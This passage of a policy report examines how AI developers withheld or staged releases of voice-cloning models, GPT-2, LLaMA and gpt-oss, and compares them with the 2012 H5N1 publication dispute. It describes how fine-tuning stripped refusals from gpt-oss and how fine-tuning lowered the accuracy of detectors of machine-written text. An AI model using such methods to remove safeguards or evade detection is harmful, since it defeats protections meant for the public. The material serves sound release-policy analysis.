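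The 2020 rule put less weight than the 2019 decision on how good the copies were. The leaders wanted several layers of barriers between the technology and a bad actor, and that reason still applies when the copies improve. The rule was also broader, covering text-to-speech models in general and not only those that could copy a new voice.

### Google's premises today

The need for clean training data was real when Google cited it. In January 2023, Wang, Chen and colleagues reported in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* that existing systems still required studio-quality recordings and got worse when trained on speech gathered from the internet. Their system, Microsoft's VALL-E, removed much of that requirement. They trained it on 60,000 hours of audiobook readings by more than 7,000 people, about 75 times as much speech as Google's researchers had used.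 The recordings were noisier than those in earlier collections, and the transcripts contained mistakes because speech recognition software produced them.

VALL-E treats speech much as a chatbot treats text. A separate program first compresses the sound into codes, with eight codes for each of 75 moments per second, so ten seconds of speech becomes 6,000 codes. To copy a voice, the user supplies a three-second recording, its transcript and the new text. VALL-E then continues the sequence of codes in the same voice. It predicts the first code for each moment in order, since this carries most of the information about the speaker, and then fills in the other seven layers one at a time:

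P(all codes) = P(layer 1 | text, sample) × P(layer 2 | layer 1, text, sample) × … × P(layer 8 | layers 1 to 7, text, sample)

Another program turns the codes back into sound. Nobody has to adjust any weights for the new speaker. In Google's 2018 experiments, the method that skipped this adjustment made by far the worst copies, so anyone who wanted a good copy had to know how to retrain a network.

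Meta reported a similar change later in 2023. In *Voicebox*, Vyas, Shi and colleagues used more than 50,000 hours of speech that they had neither filtered nor enhanced. Neither project needed studio recordings, but both used audiobooks, so they don't show that any random collection of clips would work.

Voice cloning no longer requires a clean recording of the person being copied. Doctors in Rhode Island used OpenAI's Voice Engine to restore the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour, taking the sample from a video made for a school project. VALL-E even reproduces the echo of the room where the sample was recorded. A good recording still gives a better copy, and OpenAI advises customers to use a quiet room and a professional microphone, but a fraudster on a poor telephone line may not need that quality.

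Headlines about cloning a voice from two or three seconds of speech overstate how much the sample length has changed. In 2018, Google's system already worked with ten seconds, and a competing system used five. *AdaSpeech* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2021) used about a minute for a commercial service at Microsoft. The quality of copies made from short samples has improved. On the VCTK dataset, listeners gave Google's copies made from ten seconds of speech 3.51 for similarity in 2018, and VALL-E's copies made from three seconds 3.81 in 2023. The comparison is rough because the listeners and clips differed.

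Google's remaining premise, that listeners can tell a copy from the real speaker, held up for some years. VALL-E's speech sounded as natural as real recordings on VCTK, but real recordings still scored higher for similarity, at 4.29. *VALL-E 2* (2024) closed that gap on VCTK and on LibriSpeech, the audiobook collection that Google's researchers had used. According to Microsoft's *VALL-E Family*, the new system's speech scored better than the real recordings on word accuracy, naturalness and similarity. Microsoft cautions that this result comes only from those two collections. Both consist of short read sentences, and a long, emotional conversation is harder to fake, but Google could not use the same argument today.

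### What Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI held back

Before VALL-E, Microsoft had already had to decide whether to release software that could reproduce a voice from a short sample. An internal panel debated the ethics for more than two years, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. The panel had to weigh the benefit of restoring impaired people's speech against the risk of political deepfakes. Microsoft released the product, Custom Neural Voice, in full in February 2021. Microsoft verified that the speaker had consented, and a specially trained team approved each purchase.

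The table compares this report's main voice-cloning cases.

| System | Announced | Sample needed | What the public received at first | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's 2018 system | September 2018 | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | Paper and sample clips | Google decided in 2020 not to open-source text-to-speech models |
| VALL-E (Microsoft) | January 2023 | 3 seconds | Paper and sample clips | Microsoft described a better version in 2024, with no plans for public access |
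| Voicebox (Meta) | June 2023 | 2 seconds | Paper and sample clips | Outsiders wrote their own code within days |
| Voice Engine (OpenAI) | March 2024 | 15 seconds | Sample clips and a description | OpenAI now offers voice cloning to approved customers |
| VibeVoice (Microsoft) | August 2025 | Short sample | Paper, code and weights | Microsoft withdrew the code, but copies remain |

Meta gave the plainest reason for withholding its model, saying in *Introducing Voicebox* (2023) that it was not making the model or code available "because of the potential risks of misuse". It published the method so that other researchers could build on it, and described a classifier that could distinguish Voicebox's output from real speech. Voicebox made about a third as many word errors as VALL-E and ran up to 20 times faster, which gave others a reason to copy it. Speechify's *Voicebox*, an outside version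 of the code, was online by 19 June, three days after Meta's announcement. Its users would still have had to train a model on a similar scale to match Meta's.

Microsoft was less explicit about why it kept VALL-E private. Wang and colleagues warned that people could use the model to impersonate a speaker or fool voice identification, and suggested building a detector for its synthesized speech. Microsoft described the 2024 version as "purely a research project" and said that any real use should include a way for speakers to approve the use of their voice. These risks probably influenced the decision to keep the model private, but Microsoft did not say so directly.

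OpenAI let customers generate natural speech with Voice Engine's preset voices but withheld the ability to copy a voice of their choice. It first built the model in late 2022, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024). Voice Engine supplied the voices for ChatGPT from September 2023, and from November it powered a text-to-speech API with six preset voices based on recordings by professional actors. The public could therefore listen to Voice Engine for months before OpenAI announced that it could copy anyone's voice.

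OpenAI gave the cloning feature to a small group of partners, including an education company, a maker of communication aids and a hospital research institute. Its *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) sets out the conditions. Partners had to obtain the speaker's explicit consent and tell audiences that the voice was artificial. They could not let individual users create voices of their own. OpenAI added a watermark to the audio and monitored how partners used the system.

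OpenAI also meant the announcement as a warning. It called on banks to stop using voices to confirm customers' identities, and on governments to consider protecting people's voices. OpenAI was publicizing the risk rather than keeping quiet to avoid giving criminals ideas. Because voice cloning was already on sale, the warning was probably more informative for defenders than for fraudsters.

More than a year later, only a short list of partners could use the tool, BGR reported. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced "broader access" to what OpenAI now called Custom Voices, though still only for eligible customers. Under OpenAI's current rules, a customer must upload a recording of the speaker reading a fixed consent sentence, and the voice in it must match the sample. An organisation can create at most 20 voices this way. Any API customer can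 create a new voice from a written description, as long as it does not imitate a named person.

This form of staged release, which gives selected groups of users access first, let the hospital's patient benefit long before the technology was widely available. However, someone with another cloning tool could use it to produce the sentence required for the consent check. Google's 2018 experiments suggest that software that only compares voices might accept the result, so OpenAI's protection depends partly on its other checks on customers.

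### VibeVoice and the attempt to take it back

On 25 August 2025 Microsoft released VibeVoice, which generates long conversations such as podcasts. The *VibeVoice Technical Report* (2025) says the system can generate up to 90 minutes of speech with up to four speakers, and claims better results than both open-source and proprietary systems. Users could supply a voice sample for each speaker. Microsoft published the code and weights under a licence that allowed anyone to copy and change them, and released a larger version the next day. Fourteen months earlier, it had said it had no plans to give the public access to VALL-E 2.

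The open release lasted less than two weeks. Microsoft took the project down, then restored the page on 5 September without the text-to-speech code. Microsoft wrote in the log of *VibeVoice* (2025) that it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". Its documentation page, *VibeVoice-TTS*, gives "widespread misuse" as the reason for removing the installation instructions. Neither statement describes the misuse or how many people were involved.

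Microsoft's withdrawal was incomplete from the start, because it disabled its link to the larger model but kept the link to the smaller one. A group of volunteers, vibevoice-community (2025), had made a backup on 4 September and kept the code available after the withdrawal. They also added tools for training the model on new voices, which Microsoft's release had lacked. Another user uploaded the larger model again, and a copy of that upload, *VibeVoice*, is also on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

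Microsoft was more cautious with its next open voice model, VibeVoice-Realtime, released in December 2025. The model is smaller and faster, and comes with ready-made voices. According to the volunteers' notes, Microsoft removed the part that turns a recording into a new voice. This made the release partial, since people can download the weights and generate speech but were not given the means to clone a voice. The restriction resembles OpenAI's use of preset voices, except that VibeVoice users have the weights and can try to restore the missing part.

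### Fraud, deception and the question of delay

People have used cloned voices to deceive. Shortly before the New Hampshire presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received automated calls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice. Fortune (2024) reported that the authorities were investigating. Sony AI's *Not My Voice*, a study of harms from speech generators, identifies five recurring patterns of incident: consumer fraud, copies of voice actors, imitations of the dead, fake recordings of politicians, and "swatting at scale", in which callers use synthetic voices to report false emergencies and send armed police to a victim's address.

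This evidence shows that the danger Google described in 2019 was real. It is much weaker evidence of how common misuse is, because a collection of incidents doesn't establish a rate. The count could be too low if victims don't realise that a voice was artificial, or too high if they blame AI for an ordinary impersonation. Microsoft has good reason to know about misuse, but its phrase "widespread misuse" could cover anything from fraud to tasteless jokes.

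The large companies' caution did not keep voice cloning out of reach for long after 2022. When OpenAI announced Voice Engine in March 2024, several start-ups were already selling the same capability. Entrepreneur reported that investors valued one of them, ElevenLabs, at $1.1 billion in January 2024, about a year after it launched a test version. That launch came within months of OpenAI's first working version. The New Hampshire calls also took place while the public had no access to VALL-E, Voicebox or Voice Engine's cloning feature.

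The possible delay is longer for Google, since more than four years passed between its paper and VALL-E. The missing code may account for some of that time. But Chen and colleagues listed several other groups working on voice cloning in 2018, and Microsoft was selling its own version by 2021. VALL-E also used a different method and far more data, neither of which Google's code would have supplied. Withholding the code probably did little to delay good voice cloning, though it may have kept some amateurs from trying it earlier.

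Withholding could still have reduced how many people misused the technology. A free cloning button in ChatGPT would have reached many users who had never looked for a specialist service, including those who might imitate a friend for fun. VibeVoice is weak evidence for this, because Microsoft noticed misuse within days of making a good system free. The marginal risk of that release depends on how many of those users would otherwise have turned to another tool, which nobody can tell from Microsoft's account.

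## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so it at first published only a paper and a much smaller version. Over the next nine months it released three larger versions, ending with the full model. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019) described the decision to withhold the full model as the first known case of a major research organisation keeping AI work secret for safety reasons. Google had published its voice-cloning paper without code five months before OpenAI's announcement, but had not yet publicly given misuse as the reason.

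### How GPT-2 worked

GPT-2 is a neural network that estimates which word is likely to come next in a text. Multiplying these estimates gives the probability of a whole passage:

P(passage) = P(word 1) × P(word 2 | word 1) × P(word 3 | words 1 and 2) × …

During training, OpenAI adjusted the weights to make this probability as high as possible for 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. It chose pages linked from Reddit posts that had earned at least three points from other users, as a rough sign of quality. To write text, the model takes an opening from the user, adds a likely next word and repeats.

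GPT-2 was an enlarged version of OpenAI's earlier GPT, with more than ten times as many weights and more than ten times as much training text. It could answer questions, summarise and translate a little without being trained for those tasks, and it beat the previous best results on seven of eight standard language tests.

According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 produced a reasonable sample about half the time on subjects that appeared often in its training data, such as Brexit. It did worse on technical subjects, and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Users could get more control by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller collection of texts. After fine-tuning it on Amazon reviews, OpenAI could ask for a review with a chosen number of stars.

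### The four releases

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes, measured by the number of weights, and released them from smallest to largest.

| Date | Version released | Also published |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | 124 million weights | Paper, and code for generating text |
| May 2019 | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August 2019 | 774 million | A report on the release, and a template agreement for sharing models |
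| 5 November 2019 | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

The exact date of the last release comes from Synced (2019). OpenAI at first gave the sizes of the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters.

In February OpenAI withheld the three larger models, the training data and the training code. Anyone who wanted to copy the full model knew the idea and much of the method, but still had to collect the text, write the training program and pay for the computing. OpenAI knew that some researchers could do this. It hoped to limit how many organisations would do so at first, and to give others time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

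OpenAI seems to have adopted staged release only after its February announcement, which promised a public discussion in six months but did not promise to release further models. It introduced the term in May, when it said the purpose was to give people time to assess each model, discuss its implications and evaluate what happened after each release. OpenAI judged a model's danger by its size, because the larger versions wrote coherent text more reliably.

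Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily different users could get coherent text from each model size, how much human help this took, and how soon others would publish something similar. It also considered how people were using the smallest model, the demand for beneficial uses, and expert advice. It did not say how it weighed these factors. OpenAI believed that many others could already train a model equivalent to the 355-million-parameter version, which it judged riskier than the smallest model but much less risky than the full one.

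### Agreements with outside researchers

OpenAI gave four research organisations access to the larger models before releasing them to the public. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the generated text, and the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for biases in the model, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting text from fine-tuned versions. OpenAI sent partners the model, let them generate text through a secure interface (an early form of structured access), or did both.

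*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarises the agreement for partners who received the model. A partner could use the model only for the research purposes listed in its own contract, and could not pass it to anyone else or use it commercially. The partner had to update OpenAI every four weeks and submit any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds. The partner's liability was unlimited, while OpenAI's was "significantly limited".

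These terms gave OpenAI a lot of power over the people testing its model. It could suppress results only on safety grounds, which should have protected results that were merely embarrassing, but the summary mentions no outside judge of what counts as a safety ground. OpenAI did publish the first results from Cornell and Middlebury, including some that gave reasons for concern.

Each agreement took extensive negotiation, so the method was hard to extend to many researchers. Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting people once for access to several models and noted that scientists who share genetic data use related arrangements.

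### The credibility surveys

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch tested whether people found news stories by GPT-2 credible. In their first survey, the model continued a New York Times article from its opening paragraph or two. The researchers picked the most readable three or four of every 20 attempts, as a propagandist might. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger models the figure was around 75%, statistically similar to that for real New York Times articles. In August OpenAI had reported a wider gap among one group of readers, 72% for the model and 83% for the newspaper.

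The second survey tested what would happen without an editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray text such as advertisements. For each model, 200 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, read one story each. They rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4, and the researchers converted the total to a scale from 1 to 10:

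credibility = believability + accuracy + clarity − 2

The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07 on average, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The difference between the two largest was not statistically significant.

Many readers could not follow the logic of their story, and one complained that it described two past nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Others explained away the oddities, for example by saying that the story sounded like something President Trump would allow. Some suspected fake news, but none wrote that a machine might be the author.

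OpenAI said the small gap between the two largest models made it more inclined to release the full one. This was in effect an argument about marginal risk, since the 774-million-parameter model was already public. But the survey was too small to establish that the models were equally credible, and Kreps and McCain expected the difference to become significant with more readers. They also found that the full model's best stories did better, and the best stories matter most to a propagandist who can discard the bad ones. The full model received perfect ratings from 19 readers, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter model.

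Comparing each model only to the one before it is also a problem because several small steps can add up to a large one, and a developer may find each step acceptable without ever deciding whether the total is. Here the larger step was from 355 to 774 million weights, and OpenAI took it in August, before Kreps and McCain had reported the second survey. In the same post that announced this release, OpenAI said it had become "generally more cautious about releasing language models" because of research on how convincing synthetic text could be.

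### Detecting text from GPT-2

Software might be able to recognise machine-written text even if readers can't. OpenAI tested detectors on equal mixtures of GPT-2 text and web text, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The results depended on how the model chose its words. At each step, it can draw on its whole vocabulary or only on the 40 most likely words. Limiting it to 40 makes the text more predictable and so easier for software to detect.

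| Detector | Text it had to detect | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier based on how often words and word pairs appear | Smallest model, whole vocabulary | 88% |
| Same | Full model, whole vocabulary | 74% |
| Same | Smallest model, 40 likeliest words | 97% |
| Same | Full model, 40 likeliest words | 93% |
| GPT-2 itself, judging how probable a text is | GPT-2, 40 likeliest words | 83–85% |
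| RoBERTa, another language model, after fine-tuning on examples | Full model | About 95% |

An attacker could lower these figures. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and left the detector unchanged, accuracy fell to 76%. Some detectors trained on text generated with one method of choosing words did little better than guessing on text generated with another. Short texts were also harder to classify, and the RoBERTa detector needed about 70 words to exceed 90% accuracy.

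Even 95% accuracy is too low for a website that wants to remove machine-written posts automatically. Suppose that 10,000 of a million posts are machine-written and that a detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It catches 9,500 machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 written by people, so about five in six of the posts it flags are human-written. OpenAI estimated in August that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. It recommended combining detectors with human judgment and information about accounts, such as how quickly someone writes and how many accounts share an IP address.

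Researchers at Middlebury fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist-Leninist, jihadist and anarchist texts. The models quickly picked up each ideology's vocabulary and mostly kept to its arguments, though the white supremacist model once produced an attack on Christianity. Fine-tuning also made the text much harder to recognise for Grover, a detector and text generator from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. But Grover rarely flagged human writing as machine-generated, so the researchers thought that even a few flagged posts from one network could justify suspicion. They showed that extremists could produce propaganda this way, but did not test whether it would persuade anyone.

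### What OpenAI concluded about misuse

OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no working code for doing so and no large-scale misuse. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. OpenAI attributed much of the discussion to press coverage of its own announcement, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. This fits the earlier point that an announcement can attract people interested in misuse, although few seem to have acted on that interest in this case.

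Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not observe everyone who might misuse GPT-2. They could observe amateurs and moderately skilled programmers, who often discuss their plans in public. State-backed groups were the most likely to have the means and motive to misuse the model, but they don't advertise their work, and OpenAI said it could not devote significant resources to countering them. It did know that several governments had experimented with the model. OpenAI's November statement that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" was therefore reasonable evidence that spammers and internet trolls were not misusing GPT-2, but very weak evidence that intelligence services were not.

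The monitoring also covered only the smaller models, since the public did not have the largest one. OpenAI had to assume that misuse of the smaller models would give warning of misuse of the full one. That assumption fails if a model becomes useful to criminals only above a certain quality. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely as text generators became more reliable.

### The objections and OpenAI's replies

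Many researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library, called the decision an irresponsible publicity stunt. Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech and research director at Nvidia, told Axios that "we're still very far away from the risks". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the idea of a gradual release, which his institute had also adopted for Grover, but in MIT Technology Review he questioned "all the fanfare".

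OpenAI's Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage replied that they were being cautious because they were not confident that good uses would outnumber bad ones. Their colleague Dario Amodei pointed to social media companies, whose designers had not considered that they might be changing democratic debate. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, argued that AI researchers would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and would have to create them. His argument would justify practising on GPT-2 even if the model was harmless. By November OpenAI was explicitly giving this as a reason for its schedule. Others had released larger language models since August, but OpenAI kept to its plan to provide "a test case of a full staged release process".

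Anandkumar also objected that withholding the model would hurt students and academics with few resources and do little to stop malicious users. Sam Bowman of New York University called the decision a "worst-of-both-worlds compromise" that slowed research without making anyone safer in the long term. Askell and Brundage answered that OpenAI was considering access for vetted researchers, and by August it had its four partners. The many academics elsewhere still had to wait for each public release. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that private sharing could be unfair to researchers with limited computing resources.

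The third complaint was that anyone with money could copy the model. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, estimated the cost the day after the announcement. The earlier GPT had taken eight graphics processors a month to train, so a model ten times larger would need about 80. Renting a server with eight processors cost around $5,300 a month:

10 servers × $5,300 ≈ $53,000

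Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, doubled this figure to about $100,000 to allow for trial and error. Someone willing to wait ten months could buy the equipment for around $20,000. The most dangerous users, such as a foreign government trying to influence an election, could easily afford either, while small organisations that wanted to build defences might not be able to.

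OpenAI did not dispute that others could copy the model, and told Axios that this was why it had raised the alarm. Howard partly agreed, comparing a release without warning to publishing a software flaw before anyone could fix it, and argued that even a couple of months would give people time to prepare. Howard was unsure whether OpenAI should release the model, but told Axios that it had done "the right thing" and communicated it badly.

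### Two attempts to copy the model

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, tried to reproduce the full model in April and May 2019. Google lent Leahy the computing power through a programme for researchers, including a cluster of its specialised chips that ran for about a week. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimated the work at 200 hours and the remaining cloud costs at €600 to €800. Leahy promised to release the model on 1 July unless someone gave a convincing reason not to.

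On 6 June, Leahy published a long essay defending this plan, but dropped the plan a week later. Leahy had kept to it after discussing the risks for an hour with Clark and two other OpenAI researchers. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on AI risk, then changed Leahy's mind with a broader argument. The researcher argued that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous system, and that by then researchers needed to be used to waiting when a colleague raised a safety concern. Leahy still held most of the same views about GPT-2 but did not want to undermine that habit.

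The copy also turned out to be poor. Researchers compare language models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a passage of N words:

perplexity = P(passage)^(−1/N)

A perplexity of 20 means that a model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely words. OpenAI helped Leahy measure the copy's perplexity. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 8.63 and the copy 109.47. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, the figures were 18.67 and 43.79. Leahy had at first overrated the copy, partly by letting training text into the test, and now thought it wrote worse than the smallest version of GPT-2 that OpenAI had released. Leahy's *Addendum* still gives another reason for withholding the copy: a skilled person might use it as a shortcut to a better model.

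Leahy's difficulties suggest that the missing training code made the model somewhat harder to copy. Leahy used at least as much computing power as OpenAI had, but had to guess several settings, such as how quickly the weights should change during training, and an expert would probably have guessed better.

In August 2019 two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a working copy of GPT-2. According to *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, neither had worked on language models before. They took the training code and most of the settings that Grover's developers had published, and changed the code to match OpenAI's description of GPT-2. To rebuild the training data, they collected pages linked from popular Reddit posts, kept those in English, and removed near-duplicates and very short pages. Their model's perplexity was similar to GPT-2's on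 most tests.

They put the cost at about $50,000, the market price of the computing, which Google again provided. This was close to Howard's estimate before allowing for trial and error. They said they released the model because it was so easy to copy that many others could do the same, and because large language models were the best available tool for detecting text from similar models. They had tried several times to contact OpenAI's researchers about technical details but received no answer.

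OpenAI had written that same month that nobody had yet publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size. It had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, but found it hard to learn how far other laboratories had got. One group's release makes everyone else's caution less useful, and OpenAI could delay public access to a model of this size only until another capable group released one. That happened after about six months. OpenAI kept its own full model private for more than two months after the students released theirs.

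### Whether the delay was useful

Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, suggest judging a delay by the defences people can build in the meantime. A software company can fix a flaw during a delay, but nobody could fix the internet's exposure to fake text in the same way. Social media companies already looked for suspicious accounts rather than suspicious prose, and there is no clear evidence that they changed their systems because of GPT-2.

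Researchers did make use of the delay. OpenAI probably helped them most in May, when it released sample texts from all four models, about 250,000 for each model and setting. Researchers could use these to build detectors for the full model six months before it became public, but the samples gave spammers little help in generating new text. Without the delay, Kreps and McCain could still have run their surveys, but their results could not have influenced the release. OpenAI also saw people use the smaller models to complete computer code, write poetry and play text adventures, which strengthened the case for releasing the rest.

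OpenAI's example also influenced other laboratories. Grover's developers held back their largest models at first, and Hugging Face decided against releasing some of its own. Salesforce released a language model called CTRL along with an analysis of the social effects of such models.

Clark reassessed the decision in *Import AI 375* in 2024, after moving to Anthropic. He wrote that every kind of misuse on OpenAI's list had occurred, but mostly later and with much better systems. The most disruptive use was one OpenAI had not listed, producing low-grade web content for money. Clark thought OpenAI had gone wrong by imagining attackers as skilled as itself. Most misuse became common only when simple interfaces let unskilled people use the technology.

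Clark also suspects that the delay encouraged copies, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. Gokaslan and colleagues began their work because OpenAI had withheld the model, which gives his suspicion some support. But nobody can know how many people would have trained similar models anyway, and GPT-2's results gave researchers good reasons to try.

Clark's point about cost is stronger. By a rough calculation, the cost of training GPT-2 had fallen from perhaps $100,000 to between $250 and $500 in five years. Willison (2024) noted in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* that the smallest version cost $20 and took 90 minutes to train. A developer can gain months through secrecy, but can't keep a technology rare once training becomes this cheap.

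### LLaMA and the problem of trusted recipients

Meta tried restricting who could use its models rather than which sizes it released. On 24 February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, and invited researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry to apply for copies. Successful applicants had to accept a licence that ruled out commercial use. Meta hoped this managed access would help researchers who could not afford to train such models, the group Anandkumar had worried about in 2019.

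About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove the weights but could not recover copies already downloaded. Within weeks, volunteers had made the smaller models run on ordinary laptops, and a Stanford group had turned the smallest into a simple assistant for less than $600. In July 2023 Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, and allowed most commercial uses.

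Solaiman and colleagues had warned in 2019 that each additional partner makes a leak more likely. If every recipient independently has a probability p of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak among n recipients is:

P(leak) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each recipient has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a model, the risk of a leak is 0.4% with four recipients, as many as OpenAI had partners, and 63% with a thousand. A developer that shares a model widely with researchers can therefore expect a leak even if almost all of them are honest. This is one reason OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, only through an API, and companies that restricted models to selected users in 2026 mostly kept the weights to themselves. It is unclear how much harm the LLaMA leak caused, since other capable models soon became freely available.

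### Testing the worst case before release

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It released both sizes on the same day, after its own researchers had acted as attackers in a test.

The researchers trained the larger model to stop refusing harmful requests, then tried to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity, since anyone with the weights could do the same. For biology, they trained it on tasks relevant to creating biological threats and let it search the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on exercises in breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems. They then checked whether the altered model reached the "High" capability threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help towards creating a known threat.

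The altered model did not reach that level. It performed worse than o3, an OpenAI model available only as a service, which was also below the threshold. It was slightly better than other developers' open-weight models at some biological tasks but did not greatly advance what was already possible. OpenAI decided it could release the weights.

OpenAI first released a weaker version of GPT-2 and watched what people did with it to guess what they would do with a stronger one. Before releasing gpt-oss, it instead examined what a skilled attacker could do with the model it intended to release. Such a worst-case test can reveal a danger while the developer can still keep the weights private. Staging by size reveals misuse only after the developer has irreversibly released a model, though a weaker one. Middlebury's fine-tuning of GPT-2 to produce extremist propaganda was an early, small version of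 the worst-case test.

The newer method has a different weakness, because it measures what a model can do, not what people will do with it. In 2019 OpenAI learned by watching the public that amateurs quickly lost interest in GPT-2 and programmers found good uses for it, which a laboratory test can't show. The test result also holds only if OpenAI's researchers fine-tune models at least as well as later attackers, who may have better methods and more time.

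The tests for gpt-oss also focused on biology and cyberattacks, where a single success could do enormous damage. They would not have measured the harms that worried OpenAI in 2019, such as spam and fake news, which depend on how cheaply many unskilled people can use a model.

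## Biology: the bird flu papers and AI-designed proteins

Biologists argued over partial publication years before OpenAI delayed GPT-2. In December 2011 the US government asked two journals to leave out details of experiments on H5N1 bird flu. Six months later both papers had been published in full, partly because nobody had found a workable way to give the missing details to the scientists who needed them. In 2025 Microsoft researchers and the journal *Science* tried a way of doing this for a study of AI-designed proteins. Other developers have withheld material at an earlier stage, by keeping the genomes of dangerous viruses out of a model's training data.

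### Two papers on bird flu in mammals

H5N1 bird flu spreads easily among birds but rarely infects people. By 2011 it had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Scientists did not know whether the virus could evolve to spread through the air between mammals, a change that might start a pandemic. Two groups funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) found that altered viruses could spread this way between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands sent a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin sent one to *Nature*.

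The government asked NSABB, its biosecurity advisory board, to review both papers before publication. In 2005 the board had supported open publication of research that reconstructed the 1918 flu virus. This time it recommended publishing the conclusions, so that health authorities would know H5N1 could become a pandemic threat, but leaving out the data needed to repeat the experiments. NIH (2012) explained that those details might help people who wished to do harm.

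The board could only advise, so the decision was up to the authors and editors. Fouchier's group "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*. The editors said they would consider cutting the data only if flu researchers and surveillance teams around the world could still get it. The government then began working on a secure way to share the data with people who had suitable credentials. In January 2012, leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind, which they later extended.

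At a World Health Organization meeting in February, Fouchier and Kawaoka presented unpublished data and clarified their results. Most attendees wanted the full papers published late rather than redacted versions published quickly. The two researchers then revised their manuscripts.

NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. Its members read the new versions, questioned the authors and heard a classified briefing on security. When they asked about a secure sharing system, officials told them that none had yet been found. The board voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. The government accepted this advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

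### The arguments for and against publication

The papers had changed somewhat by the board's second review. One author had explained, for example, that the altered virus did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air, which made it look less dangerous than many people had assumed.

All eighteen members had Fouchier's manuscript and the same briefing, but they still disagreed about what the data meant. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out both positions. The majority thought that neither paper described a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between mammals, so the information did not allow misuse in the near term. The minority, a third of the members, thought that some of Fouchier's viruses spread this way and appeared as harmful as the original strain. They considered his data "immediately and directly enabling".

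They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected surveillance teams to check wild viruses for worrying mutations, and governments to use the results when choosing which vaccines to stockpile. The minority replied that H5N1 might evolve differently in nature, so watching for the laboratory mutations could distract from more important ones. They added that surveillance was too slow to spot a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

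There was a diplomatic argument for publication. Preparing for a pandemic depends on countries sharing viruses and data, and the majority feared that the United States would seem to be hiding information other countries needed to protect their health. WHO had warned in December that the research could undermine a new international agreement on pandemic flu, as the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *H5N1 transmissable research key documents at 1 Jan 2012* (2012) records.

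Some virologists objected to any list of approved readers. Zimmer (2011), in *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill*, quoted Vincent Racaniello's argument that the best experiments often come from unknown scientists with a fresh view of a problem. A system based on credentials would probably miss them. This is a real drawback, though it matters less when a mistake could start a pandemic.

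### Why redaction failed

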